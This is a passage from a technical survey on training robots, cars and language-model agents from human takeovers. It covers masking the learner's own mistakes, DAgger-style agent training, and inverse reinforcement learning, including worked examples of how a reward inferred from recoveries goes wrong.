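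The timing of the training mattered a lot. Ye and colleagues also took models already trained on error-free solutions and trained them on the error data, updating only a small set of added weights. Accuracy did not improve significantly, with or without masking. Updating all the weights worked if there was enough data, but this amounts to continuing the original training. Noticing errors was much easier to learn, and a small adjustment to a model trained on error-free solutions let it detect its own errors with over 99% accuracy.

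Applying the result on masking to takeovers would be risky because Ye and colleagues inserted errors at random into otherwise correct solutions. Suppose that at some point in a solution, half of the examples contain an error, and the errors are spread evenly over ten wrong steps. Each wrong step then appears in 5% of the examples and the correct step in 50%, so a model that writes the most likely step will still write the correct one. This may be why so many errors did so little harm.

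A learner's own mistakes are usually less varied. If a car drifts outward on the same bend every time, every takeover log from that bend shows the same bad steering just before the driver steps in. No log shows the right steering at that point, because the driver's repairs come later. Training on those steps won't necessarily make the drift much worse, since the car already steers that way, but it will help keep the drift in place. Masking is therefore likely to matter more for takeovers than it did for these math problems.

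*FailPoint-X* includes a small robot test of the effect of copying mistakes. In one version, about 5% of the training examples came from the original policy's own steps just before and during the start of a failure, and the rest came from takeovers. The resulting policy succeeded from 53.5% of the held-out failures, which is not clearly different from the 51.9% for takeovers alone, so including a few bad steps did no obvious harm to recovery. However, this version also used a learned estimate of value to decide which examples to train on more often, so it doesn't isolate the effect of copying mistakes.

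### Training on failed attempts with the mistakes masked

More recent work has mostly used a model's own mistakes instead of artificial ones. In *Reflective Recovery*, Chen, Pi and colleagues (2026) had a language model attempt 3,000 hard math problems several times each. They cut each failed solution off halfway and gave the same model five tries at continuing from there. If a continuation reached the right answer, they added it to the training data and masked the first half. The comparison model trained on the same number of solutions that had been correct throughout.

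On the 2025 AIME, a math competition, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 30.0% before training, 34.7% after training on correct solutions and 37.5% after training on recoveries. Training on recoveries also gave higher scores on the other six tests, and with a larger model. But many of the margins are small. The AIME has 30 problems, so 2.8 points is less than one problem, although Chen and colleagues averaged over 32 attempts at each. Cutting the failed solutions off at three quarters of their length instead of half helped on one test and hurt on several others. Some of the halves may also contain no mistake, if the solution only went wrong later. The main comparison is between two kinds of data, so it doesn't measure what the masking contributed.

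For agents that use tools, the method closest to learning from takeovers is a version of DAgger. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026; a different group from the one behind FailPoint-X) trained small language models to fix faults in real software, with a larger model as the teacher. Either the student or the teacher acted at each turn, and the student acted more often as training went on. As in the original DAgger, the teacher labeled every turn, whoever acted. The student trained only on these labels, so its own bad turns stayed in the conversation as context but were never training targets.

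They measured success on 466 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software problems. All of these tasks begin from an ordinary start.

| Training method | 4-billion-parameter student | 8-billion-parameter student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Imitating the teacher's successful runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| Student acts first, then the teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Student and teacher alternate at random (DAgger) | 27.3% | 29.8% |

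The method in the third row looks most like a takeover, but unlike a human who takes over, the teacher also labeled the student's turns. Both methods that included the student's mistakes did better than imitating clean runs.

Li, Qiang and colleagues also measured how much the smaller student's choices differed from the teacher's in the states the student reached. With plain imitation, the gap shrank at first, then grew by about a quarter as training continued. With the two mixed methods, it stayed small. This is another case of covariate shift, and it suggests that the benefit came from labels in the states the student visits.

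Training on mistakes did not reduce these students' ordinary skill. Unlike the robot in FailPoint-X, they had labels for every part of the task, including the opening. The teacher also gave commands in the same form the students would later use, so they had no slow joystick control to imitate.

### Terminal agents and the value of errors

In *ReTerm*, Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained an agent almost exactly as one would from takeovers. The agent controls a computer by typing commands in a terminal. They let it attempt tasks and saved the state of the computer whenever it failed. A stronger model then continued from that state. It could read the whole failed attempt but got no information about why the attempt had failed the hidden tests. The researchers kept the continuations that passed the tests and met several other standards, and trained the agent on about 6,000 of them, with the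 failed attempt masked.

All of this training data started from failures, yet the agent's score from ordinary starts rose from 20.2% to 25.8% on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 benchmark. The reverse happened to the robot trained only on takeovers. The terminal agent and its teacher typed the same kind of commands, which removes one of the robot's problems. A teacher repairing a failed attempt also has to reread the task, inspect the files and test the result, which is also useful in an ordinary run. The operator in FailPoint-X, by contrast, had no reason to repeat the opening moves of a task already half done.

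The gain may have come partly from imitating a stronger model rather than from recovery itself. A comparison with the same number of clean runs by the same teacher would settle this, but the main results don't include one. The gain is also only five more tasks out of the benchmark's 89. The next stage provides somewhat better evidence. Xie and colleagues continued with reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from whether its own attempts succeed. Practicing only from ordinary starts brought it to 28.0%, while adding practice from its own failures brought it to 34.8%. With that addition, four out of every five groups of attempts still began from ordinary starts.

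Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, found less reason to value errors. They had DeepSeek-V3.2 attempt 1,100 hard terminal tasks five times each, then trained student models on either the shortest or the longest successful attempt at each task. The students trained on the longest attempts did slightly worse, even though those attempts had more turns with errors (3.8 on average, compared with 2.7) and so presumably more recoveries.

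| Training data | Turns per run | Turns with errors | Smaller student | Larger student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest successful runs | 8.9 | 2.7 | 6.0% | 13.9% |
| Longest successful runs | 12.2 | 3.8 | 5.2% | 12.7% |

This result doesn't necessarily contradict Ye and colleagues, who got better results with more errors, because the experiment hardly changed how common errors were. The longest runs had more errors but also more of everything else, so errors made up about 30% of the turns in the shortest runs and 31% in the longest. The experiment shows that longer runs with more mistakes are not automatically better training data, but it didn't test what would happen if the share of errors rose while everything else stayed the same.

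In a second test, Yang and colleagues kept only runs without error messages, which left 1,700 of the 8,100 runs from DeepSeek-V3.2. The larger student's score fell only from 20.6% to 19.1%, so it could learn most of what it had learned before without seeing an error message. Students of three other teachers lost between four and six points under the same filter. The filter removed most of the data and probably many of the harder tasks, so it is unclear how much of these losses came from the missing errors.

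In a third test, they trained students only on failed runs. The larger student reached 16.1% after 2,500 failed runs by DeepSeek-V3.2, up from 3.4% without training. That is slightly more than it reached after 8,100 successful runs by Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger agent. The smaller student gained only one point from the failed runs. A failed run can evidently contain many good steps, at least for a student capable enough to benefit from them.

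Yang and colleagues think the good steps are mostly those where the agent inspects its surroundings, for example by reading a file before changing it. To test this, they masked the turns in which the teacher only looked at something. The student could still read these turns but was no longer trained to produce them. The larger student's score dropped from 20.6% to 13.8%. Masking therefore lowers performance if it covers behavior the learner needs. If an engineer masks everything an agent did before a takeover, the agent isn't trained on its useful file checks either.

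### What the conflicting results mean for takeovers

The studies disagree about whether errors are useful, but their methods differ so much that most of the disagreement may not be real. Ye and colleagues inserted errors at random and trained models from scratch. Yang and colleagues used errors that a capable teacher happened to make and then fixed. Xie and colleagues' setup is the only one of the three that resembles a human takeover. They used the learner's own failures, and argue that artificial errors may differ from the ones an agent really makes.

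The evidence conflicts more clearly on whether a model can learn to recover late in its training. Ye and colleagues found that training a small set of added weights was not enough to teach math models to recover. The robot in FailPoint-X learned with much the same technique, and it succeeded after failures more than twice as often as before. The results might differ because the robot had to learn movements for situations it could see, while the math models had to change how they wrote solutions. Nobody has tested both under the same conditions.

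There is little evidence about the effect of masking itself. Ye and colleagues compared training with and without it in a setting where the errors were random, and found no important difference. *Reflective Recovery* and *ReTerm* both use masking and report improvements, but their main comparisons leave the masking unchanged. The case for masking the learner's mistakes before takeovers rests mostly on the argument that these mistakes are repetitive, and on the fact that they are easy to find in the log.

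However, the log records only who was acting, and people's corrections are often wrong. If a mask excludes the learner's steps but keeps every human step as a target, the learner will pick up the driver's late, hard jerk of the wheel as readily as the smooth steering that follows.

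## How a reward inferred from recoveries goes wrong

A reward inferred from recoveries could also guide ordinary driving if the driver pursues the same reward in both situations. But a learner that ignores where the car was when the driver took over can infer that the driver prefers being off center. Even if the learner accounts for the car's starting position, several rewards may fit the recoveries and lead to very different ordinary driving.

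### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Methods for inferring a reward often assume that it is a weighted sum of features. A feature is a measured quantity, such as distance from the lane center. If ζ is a stretch of driving, f(ζ) is the list of its feature totals and θ is the list of weights, then

reward(ζ) = θ · f(ζ) = θ₁f₁(ζ) + θ₂f₂(ζ) + …

A negative weight on distance from the center means that the driver dislikes being off center.

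The difficulty is that many sets of weights explain the same behavior. If every weight is zero, for example, all driving is equally good, so whatever the driver did was optimal. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a way to choose. Among all the probability distributions over trajectories that match the human's average features, they take the one with the highest entropy, which means that it adds no preferences beyond those needed for the match. That distribution has the form

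P(ζ | s₀, θ) = exp(θ · f(ζ)) / Z(s₀, θ)

where s₀ is the starting state. Z adds up exp(θ · f) over every trajectory that begins at s₀, so that the probabilities sum to one. Trajectories with equal rewards are equally likely, and one extra unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. The model therefore expects people to make mistakes, but fewer of the costly ones.

Ziebart and colleagues used it to learn the route preferences of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh from over 100,000 miles of driving. On trips left out of the training data, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4% for a model that always picked the fastest route.

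The formula is exact only if each action always has the same result in a given situation. On an icy road, the same turn of the wheel may or may not bring the car back. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the formula then treats people as if they could control chance outcomes. A version called maximum causal entropy corrects this, and its gradient has the same form as the one below.

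To find the weights, the learner looks for those that make the recorded driving most probable:

1. Taking the logarithm of the probability gives θ · f(ζ) − log Z(s₀, θ).
2. The derivative of θ · f(ζ) with respect to the weights is f(ζ), the human's feature totals.
3. The derivative of log Z is the sum of f(ζ′) exp(θ · f(ζ′)) over all trajectories ζ′ from s₀, divided by Z. This is the same as the sum of P(ζ′ | s₀, θ) f(ζ′), which is the average feature totals that the model predicts from s₀.
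4. Subtracting one from the other gives the gradient:

gradient = f(ζ) − E[f(ζ′) | s₀, θ]

The learner averages this over all the recordings, moves the weights a little in that direction, and repeats until the gradient is zero. If drivers steer hard more often than the model predicts, the weight on hard steering goes up.

If people choose as the model assumes, its predictions at their true weights match what they do on average, so the average gradient there is zero. This holds for any mixture of starting states, as long as the learner compares each recording with predictions made from the state where that recording starts. The bad states in which takeovers begin are therefore not a problem in themselves.

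### Comparing recoveries with ordinary driving

Computing the predicted features takes the most work. At every update, the learner must predict how a car with the current weights would drive. To do this from the start of each takeover, the engineer needs a simulator that can restart with the car drifting toward the outer line at the recorded speed. Engineers can more easily run the current policy from ordinary starts, as they already do when testing it, and average the features from those runs. But then the learner is comparing a human who started near the outer line with a car that started in the middle. The human's total offset will be larger however well they drive, and the learner can only account for this by raising the weight on offset.

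An example with two features shows how wrong a reward inferred from recoveries can be. The features are total lane offset, d, and hard steering, h. The driver's true weights are −1 on d and −0.5 on h, and each starting state offers two options.

| Start | Option | d | h | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off center | Hard return | 2 | 1 | −2.5 |
| Off center | Gentle return | 3 | 0 | −3.0 |
| Centered | Hold | 0 | 0 | 0 |
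| Centered | Swerve | 1 | 1 | −1.5 |

From the off-center start, the hard return is better by 0.5, so the driver chooses it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.5)), or 62%. The average features of the recoveries are (2.38, 0.62), where d is the first feature. From the centered start, the driver swerves 18% of the time, which gives average features of (0.18, 0.18).

Now let the learner begin with the true weights. If it compares the recoveries with predictions from the off-center start, the gradient is zero and it stays where it is. If it compares them with ordinary driving, the gradient is (2.38 − 0.18, 0.62 − 0.18), or (+2.20, +0.44), and it moves away from the right answer. With updates of half the gradient, this is what happens:

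| Updates | Weight on d | Weight on h | Swerves from the center | Hard returns from off center |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | −0.50 | 18% | 62% |
| 1 | +0.10 | −0.28 | 45% | 41% |
| 2 | +1.06 | −0.20 | 70% | 22% |
| 3 | +1.90 | −0.24 | 84% | 11% |

After one update, the learner already infers that the driver likes being off center. The updates never converge, because the recoveries have an average offset of 2.38 and no mixture of holding and swerving can average more than 1. The gradient for offset therefore stays at or above +1.38, and the probability of swerving keeps rising toward 100%.

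The last column can be used to catch the error. The driver made a hard return 62% of the time, but after three updates the learned reward predicts 11%, so it no longer fits even the recoveries it came from. An engineer would notice this by simulating the learned reward from a few recorded takeover states, but might miss it by only checking whether the average features are getting closer to the human's, since the swerving car's offset does move toward the human's.

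Ending the recording too early can cause a similar error. A driver accepts a hard turn because it shortens the time off center, but much of that benefit comes after the turn. If the driver lets go of the wheel right after turning, the log may include the hard steering but not the smaller offset it led to. If both returns had the same total offset up to the moment of handing back, the only recorded difference would be the hard steering, and a driver who chose it 62% of the time would appear to give it a weight of +0.5 instead of −0.5. To avoid this, the learner has to assign a value to the state in which the takeover ends. Gleave and Toyer warn that many inverse reinforcement learning programs wrongly treat everything after the end of a recording as worth zero.

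### Several rewards fit the same recoveries

Starting the predictions from the right state removes the false gradient, but in this example it doesn't recover the driver's weights, θ_d and θ_h. The hard return has a reward of 2θ_d + θ_h and the gentle one has 3θ_d, so the choice between them depends only on θ_h − θ_d. From the 62%, the learner can infer only that this difference is 0.5.

The true weights have that difference, but so do weights of +0.5 on offset and +1.0 on hard steering. These weights give the hard return a reward of 2.0 and the gentle one 1.5, so the predicted share of hard returns is again 62%. But they also give a centered car a reward of 1.5 for swerving and 0 for holding the lane, so a car trained on this reward would swerve 82% of the time on an ordinary road.

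The learner's final weights depend on its starting weights. With the correct comparison, every update raises one weight by as much as it lowers the other. A learner that starts with both weights at zero therefore stops at −0.25 for offset and +0.25 for hard steering. This reward makes holding and swerving equally good, so the car swerves half the time.

Recording more takeovers of the same kind doesn't help. Adding the same amount c to both weights adds 3c to the reward of each return, so the choice stays the same. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows more generally that a policy depends only on differences between the options in a state, so raising all of them equally doesn't change behavior. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe which combinations of weights can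 be learned from behavior when the reward is a weighted sum. The learner can move the weights in some directions without changing the probability of any trajectory from the given starts. Raising both weights equally in the lane example is one such direction. In all other directions, the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of recordings.

Some of this ambiguity affects all inverse reinforcement learning and does little damage. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied which changes to a reward leave the best policy unchanged. One is multiplying the whole reward by a positive number. Another is potential shaping, which gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and, when later rewards are not discounted, adds a bonus of Φ(s′) − Φ(s) for each move from s to s′. For example, a car might gain one point for every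 ten centimeters it moves toward the center and lose one for every ten centimeters it moves away. A swerve out and back then earns no net bonus, and all routes between the same two states collect the same total bonus, so the best route stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, no other kind of change is guaranteed to preserve the best policy.

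According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), a learner can't tell a reward from its shaped versions, however much behavior it observes in one environment. In some environments, though, behavior can determine a reward up to a constant if the reward depends only on the state. An engineer who plans to use the reward in the same car on the same roads can mostly ignore shaping, since it doesn't change which driving is best.

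We can't ignore the difference between weights of (−1, −0.5) and (+0.5, +1.0), because it changes what the car does in the center of the lane. Gleave and Toyer distinguish ambiguities that never affect the best policy from those that do, perhaps only in states that nobody demonstrated. The states missing from ordinary demonstrations tend to be unusual, but recoveries can leave out the states in which the car spends nearly all its time.

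With ordinary driving by the same person as well as the recoveries, the learner could find both weights here. The 18% swerve rate implies that θ_d + θ_h is −1.5. Together with the difference of 0.5, this gives the true weights, −1 and −0.5. Ordinary driving alone determines only the sum, so weights of −1.5 and 0 would fit it perfectly but wrongly predict a hard return 82% of the time.

Theorists have found the same pattern across environments. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that seeing a person act in two environments that differ in their dynamics or in how the future is discounted is typically enough to identify the reward up to a constant. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a test for this based on the rank of a matrix, which is in effect the number of independent equations in the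 data, and extends the result to rewards built from features. These theorems don't cover the lane example directly, because a takeover and an ordinary drive differ in where they start and not in how the car responds, but extra situations help there for the same reason.

The ordinary driving at the end of a long takeover can also help the learner separate the two weights.

### Features that emergencies never vary

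Comfort is harder to learn from recoveries than offset or steering. A third feature in the example could be the sideways acceleration on ordinary bends. Neither return includes an ordinary bend, so this feature is zero for both, and any weight on it fits the data equally well. The gradient for that weight is zero at every update, so the weight stays at its initial value, usually zero. A car trained with a weight of zero would take bends without accounting for passenger comfort. The learner would end up with the same weight if the driver didn't care about comfort.

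In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) studied this kind of gap with a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee across a table. People demonstrating the task may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and pass at varying distances from a laptop. The robot can't tell whether they don't mind how close the cup gets to the laptop or just weren't paying attention to the distance. Other features stay constant or rarely come up in the demonstrations, for example because an obstacle sits at the edge of the robot's reach.

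Their method looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations and takes the variation as a sign of neglect. The robot then names the feature it is uncertain about and asks for more demonstrations. In a study with 12 people, who gave new demonstrations under three conditions, the learned reward improved only when the robot named the feature:

| What the person got before demonstrating again | Change in performance |
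|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 |
| A view of the robot acting on its current reward | −0.016 |
| The name of the feature the robot was uncertain about | +0.021 |

Performance means the true reward of the movements that the learned reward ranks highest, scaled so that the best and worst available movements differ by one unit. The changes are small, and part of the gain may come from the extra emphasis that Merker and colleagues gave the named feature in the learning step. Still, the participants knew all four goals of the task and got a reminder before each condition, and watching the robot's behavior was no better than no guidance. A person who takes over has also just watched the learner act, and often nobody has told them which features it is missing.

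However, the method would probably not find the missing comfort weight in takeover data, because it treats low variation in a feature as evidence that people were controlling that feature carefully. If sideways acceleration on ordinary bends is zero in every recovery, it never varies, so it would look like the feature the driver controlled best.

### MEReQ: learning only what the human wants changed

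Chen, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *MEREQ*, tested reward inference on takeovers directly. (This is a different group from the one behind *Reflective Recovery*.) Their method, MEReQ, starts with a policy that does the task well but not in the way the human prefers. They assume that this policy maximizes some unknown reward r, and that the human's reward is

r_human = r + θ_R · f_R

where f_R contains the features on which the human and the policy disagree. The added part is the residual reward, and MEReQ infers only that. A technique called residual Q-learning then adjusts the policy using the residual reward and the old policy, so nobody has to know r. If a highway policy already avoids collisions and keeps up its speed, the takeovers only need to show which lane the human prefers.

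The gradient for θ_R is again the human's features minus the predicted ones, added up over all takeovers. The exact formula gives each predicted segment the same length as the human's but doesn't explicitly give it the same starting state. To compute it, Chen, Tang and colleagues use an approximation:

predicted features ≈ (total steps under human control / T) × average features of a simulated run of T steps

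They run the current policy in the simulator, compute its average features per step, and multiply by the number of steps the human controlled. This accounts for the length of the takeovers. But it compares whole runs of the policy with segments that begin when something has gone wrong, which is the same mistake as in the lane example.

MEReQ also counts some of the policy's own behavior as expert data. Like Spencer and colleagues' method, it treats the first part of each uninterrupted stretch as "good enough".

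Chen, Tang and colleagues used two simulated tasks with programmed experts, whose true reward they knew. On a three-lane highway, the starting policy changed lanes freely and the expert preferred the rightmost lane. In the other, a robot arm pushed a wine bottle to a goal, and the expert preferred to push near the bottom so that the bottle wouldn't tip. The expert took over and let go according to fixed rules. With the bottle, for example, it took over when the tool had been too high for five steps in a row, and let go after three in a row with the tool low and the bottle moving. They ran every method with eight random seeds and ten rounds of data collection.

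For the bottle task, they compared policies that had all reached the point where the expert controlled at most 10% of steps:

| Policy | Average reward over 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Programmed expert | −115.9 |
| MEReQ | −140.5 |
| HG-DAgger, starting from the old policy | −157.5 |
| MEReQ without the uninterrupted stretches | −184.7 |
| Plain maximum-entropy method, starting from the old policy | −214.1 |
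| Cloning with extra weight on takeovers | −228.1 |
| Plain maximum-entropy method, starting from a random policy | −231.1 |

Individual runs varied a lot, with standard deviations between 26 and 56. Even so, policies with similarly low takeover rates differed by up to 90 points in average reward, so a low takeover rate doesn't show that a policy shares the expert's preferences.

MEReQ did 44 points worse without the uninterrupted stretches, a larger difference than the 29 points between this reduced version and the plain fine-tuned method. The reduced version also did worse than HG-DAgger, which infers no reward. On the bottle task, MEReQ needed about 2,300 steps of expert control to bring takeovers down to 5% of steps when it used the stretches, and about 3,300 when it didn't. On the highway, it needed about 2,250 with them and 2,000 without, a difference well within the margin of error.

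Chen, Tang and colleagues say that the uninterrupted stretches reduce the gradient's variance. When the policy is nearly right, the expert rarely takes over, so each round adds only a few varied takeover steps, and a gradient computed from those steps alone is noisy. Including the many uninterrupted steps makes it steadier.

The equations suggest another explanation, which the experiments did not test. Late in training, the policy keeps the tool low most of the time. The expert takes over only when the tool has been too high for a while, so the expert's segments probably contain more high positions than the policy's ordinary runs. The approximation would then make height look desirable, just as recoveries made lane offset look desirable. Adding uninterrupted stretches to the expert data would reduce this error. In the lane example, adding nine of the driver's ordinary choices for every recovery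 shrinks the false gradient at the true weights from (+2.20, +0.44) to (+0.22, +0.04). The probability of swerving then settles at 31%, which is still too high but far from 100%.

Both explanations predict trouble when takeovers become rare, so we can't tell from the published results which is right. The false comparison should matter less early in training, because the policy's own runs contain many of the same bad states, and this may be why MEReQ works as well as it does. Collecting many more takeovers from a fixed policy would help test this, since it would average out noise but leave any bias in place. A more direct test would be to restart the simulator from the recorded takeover states and see whether the stretches still help.

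The uninterrupted stretches also have a drawback, because they are the policy's own steps. Using them as expert data means treating any flaw the human tolerates as something the human wants. The car that always drives 30 centimeters too close to the line would supply hours of "expert" data for driving there.

Chen, Tang and colleagues also tested MEReQ with a human supervisor, who used a keyboard on the simulated highway and a SpaceMouse on a real robot arm. They ran three trials of each method, stopping each trial when the person controlled less than 5% of steps. MEReQ needed an average of 654 steps of human control on the highway and 423 on the robot arm's bottle task, compared with 1,270 and 564 for the plain fine-tuned method. They did not test a version without the stretches in these trials.

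### When recoveries give no bias

The starting state causes no problem if the learner compares each recovery with what its current weights predict from the same state, and accounts for what follows the handover. The recorded state must also include everything that influenced the driver. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of methods for inferring travelers' preferences, warns that when states leave something out, the learned reward can absorb people's beliefs, their constraints and how the data were selected. If a driver brakes hard for a child whom the car's sensors missed, the log will contain hard braking on an empty road, and the learner will attribute it to the driver's preferences.

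The learner also needs a roughly correct model of how people choose during a takeover, including when they step in and which options they think they have. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured the effect of a wrong model. They simulated people with systematic biases, such as looking only a few steps ahead, and had a learner infer the reward as if those people made only random mistakes. The learner could do worse than if it had kept its original guess.

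Biased behavior was often more informative than perfect behavior when the learner had the right model of the bias. In a simulated merging task with four possible rewards, a driver who planned seven steps ahead acted much the same under all of them, so the learner found out almost nothing about which one was right. A driver who planned only three steps ahead acted differently depending on the reward, and the learner could in effect rule out half of the possibilities. A late, hard jerk of the wheel might likewise be useful evidence if the learner accounts for how slowly people react after taking over, but a learner that treats the jerk as a considered choice will set the weight on hard steering too high.

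Even when the comparison and the model of the driver are right, the learner's estimates are reliable only for the combinations of weights that the recoveries determine. To estimate the rest, it needs ordinary driving by the same person or another source, such as direct questions about comfort. Without these, the inferred reward is still good for choosing how to return from off-center positions like those in the log. In the lane example, every pair of weights with the right difference predicts hard returns 62% of the time, including the pair that would make a centered car swerve.

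## What the moment of a takeover, or its absence, says about reward

The methods in the last section learn mostly from how a driver drives after taking the wheel. The decision to take the wheel is also evidence about reward, because the driver could have left the car alone. Every stretch in which the driver did nothing is evidence too. To use this evidence, a learner needs to know how much effort a takeover requires, which options the driver saw, and whether the driver was watching the road.

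### Stepping in as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat many kinds of human behavior as choices that reveal a reward. For each kind, the learner needs a choice set, meaning the options it assumes the human was choosing among. It also needs a "grounding", a rule ψ that turns each option into a trajectory so that the learner can work out its reward. The probability that a human with reward r picks option x from the choice set C is

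P(x | r, C) = exp(β · r(ψ(x))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(x′)))

where the sum runs over every option x′ in C. The number β measures how reliably the human picks the better options. At zero they choose at random, and at very high values they almost always choose the best. The maximum-entropy formula is the case where β is 1 and the options are all the trajectories from the starting state.

Jeon and colleagues use "correction" for a push on a moving robot arm, which is narrower than the sense used here. Suppose the arm is following a path ξ_R and a person pushes it aside by Δq. The options are all the pushes the person could have given. The grounding bends the rest of the path smoothly to fit the push, using a matrix A⁻¹ that moves neighboring points along with the pushed one:

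P(Δq | r) = exp(β · r(ξ_R + A⁻¹Δq)) / Σ exp(β · r(ξ_R + A⁻¹Δq′))

A person with an off switch has only two options, to press it or do nothing. If they press it, the robot stays where it is for the rest of the task, and ξ_off is the path that results. If they do nothing, it continues along ξ_R. So

P(off | r) = exp(β · r(ξ_off)) / [exp(β · r(ξ_off)) + exp(β · r(ξ_R))]

Pressing the switch shows that the person preferred a motionless robot to what the robot was about to do. It doesn't show what they would have liked the robot to do instead.

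A takeover fits the same pattern, except that the human drives instead of making the robot stand still. The kind of feedback a person chooses is also evidence, and Jeon and colleagues call this choice "meta-choice". Someone who switches a robot off could have pushed it or spoken to it instead. Similarly, a driver who grabs the wheel when a tap on the brake would have slowed the car presumably thought that slowing down was not enough.

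### The effort of taking over

Let D be how much better the driver expects things to go if they step in than if they let the car continue. Taking over also costs effort, c, measured in the same units as reward. With only these two options, the formula becomes

P(take over) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(D − c)))

Suppose β is 1, stepping in would improve the outcome by D = 1, and the effort of stepping in is c = 2. Then D − c is −1, and the driver steps in 27% of the time. If a learner leaves out c, the only value of D that gives 27% is −1, so it infers that its own driving was better than the driver's would have been.

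The learner infers D − c instead of D. If c is constant, the error is the same in every situation, so comparisons between situations are still correct. When a driver takes over 27% of the time on one bend and 73% on another, D is 2 units higher on the second bend, whatever c is. So the learner can rank the bends by how badly it drives them, but it can't tell on which ones its driving is acceptable.

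However, c probably isn't constant. A driver whose hands are already on the wheel can step in more easily than one who has to put down a cup of coffee. If drivers keep their hands on the wheel in town and relax on the highway, the learner will overestimate how well it drives on highways. An engineer could estimate c by staging faults of known severity in a simulator, but would have to do this separately for each kind of situation.

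### Options the driver didn't have

A learner can also be wrong about the choice set. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper bag beside it. A robot that assumes they compared both bags will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging and high prices.

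This mistake is easy to make when takeovers are urgent. Suppose a driver looks up and sees a box on the road just ahead. Moving smoothly into the next lane would be best, and the car's sensors show that the lane is free. The driver has no time to check, so they can only brake hard or let the car hit the box, and they brake. A learner that assumes they also considered the lane change will infer that they prefer hard braking to changing lanes. More takeovers of this kind will only strengthen this wrong inference.

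Freedman and colleagues simulated a person demonstrating routes across small grids, some of which contain lava. The regret in the table is how much less true reward the learner gets when it makes a wrong assumption about the person's options than when it knows the real ones. A negative number means the wrong assumption happened to help.

| Options the learner assumes | Did the person have the best option? | Average regret |
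|---|---|---|
| Some real options missing | Yes | 0.04 |
| Extra options added | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing and some added | Yes | −0.001 |
| Extra options added | No | 0.23 |
| Some missing and some added | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, since a slightly wrong belief often leads to the same best route. When the person had the best option, the mistakes were nearly harmless on average. Freedman and colleagues also proved a general version of this: if the person would make the same choice from either set, and the two sets are equally likely to be swapped, the average regret is exactly zero, because swapping them turns each loss into an equal gain. This is less reassuring when a learner always makes the same mistake in the same direction.

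The last row is much worse, with a regret of up to 24.7 in a single case. In this row, the person's choice can be the worst option the learner considers, and the learner then infers the opposite of what the person wants. This can happen with the driver who brakes for the box. If the learner considers different ways of steering and braking but leaves out the option of letting the car hit the box, hard braking may be the worst option it considers. It would then infer that the driver enjoys hard braking. If the collision is included, the learner can at least account for what the braking avoided.

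Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, since this makes the worst case less likely. For takeovers, the most important option to include is leaving the learner in control. The experiments use small grids with mostly random choice sets and 24 cases per row, so the exact regrets would not carry over to a car.

### When people actually step in

The choice model assumes that a person compares two futures at a given moment. The user study in *Q-OIL* (November 2026) offers some evidence of what people react to in practice. Its eight participants supervised a simulated robot arm in 24 runs, or about 200,000 time steps. They usually stepped in after progress had stalled, not after a single bad action.

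The study turned this pattern into a rule. A reference policy for each task supplies V*(s), an estimate of how close state s is to success. Progress over the last k steps is

V*(sₜ) − V*(sₜ₋ₖ)

The simulated supervisor becomes more likely to step in when progress falls below a threshold. One version of this rule, with the same window and threshold for every person and task, was then tested on human data that had not been used to choose those values.

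| Rule for predicting a takeover | Predictions that were right | Takeovers it predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Random guesses at the true rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| The robot's current action is poor | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Recent progress is low | 17.5% | 60.6% |

The progress rule did best, but more than four in five of its predictions were wrong. It was more useful for comparing training methods. Simulated supervisors that followed it ranked six methods in the same order as four real people did, while simulated supervisors that reacted to single poor actions ranked them differently.

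The instructions may explain part of the finding. Participants were supposed to step in when the robot was failing or making too little progress, so it isn't surprising that low progress predicted when they did. The slow tabletop task may also have contributed, since robots often stall in such tasks and sudden disasters are rare. In a different setting, a driver protecting a passenger from an uncomfortable swerve might react to a single action.

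The study also measured the quality of the human actions by comparing the steps needed to reach the goal after the human's action with the steps needed after the best action. The average ratio was 3.16 for takeovers and 1.91 for the ordinary demonstrations. Some of this gap may exist because takeovers begin in awkward positions where a good action is harder to find.

In 83.0% of takeover segments, people made slower progress than the reference policy would have, and in 30.1% they ended up further from success than when they started. These may not all be mistakes, since an operator who pulls the gripper back before trying again is recovering, and this can count as negative progress if the segment ends before the new attempt.

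### Which step to blame

If people react to a lack of progress, the step just before a takeover may not be the faulty one. Suppose one bad steering command makes the car start to drift, and the car then holds a steady course toward the line for three seconds before the driver takes over. The last command before the takeover may have been sensible for a car in that position, or even a small improvement. A learner that penalizes only this command would learn to avoid the wrong command.

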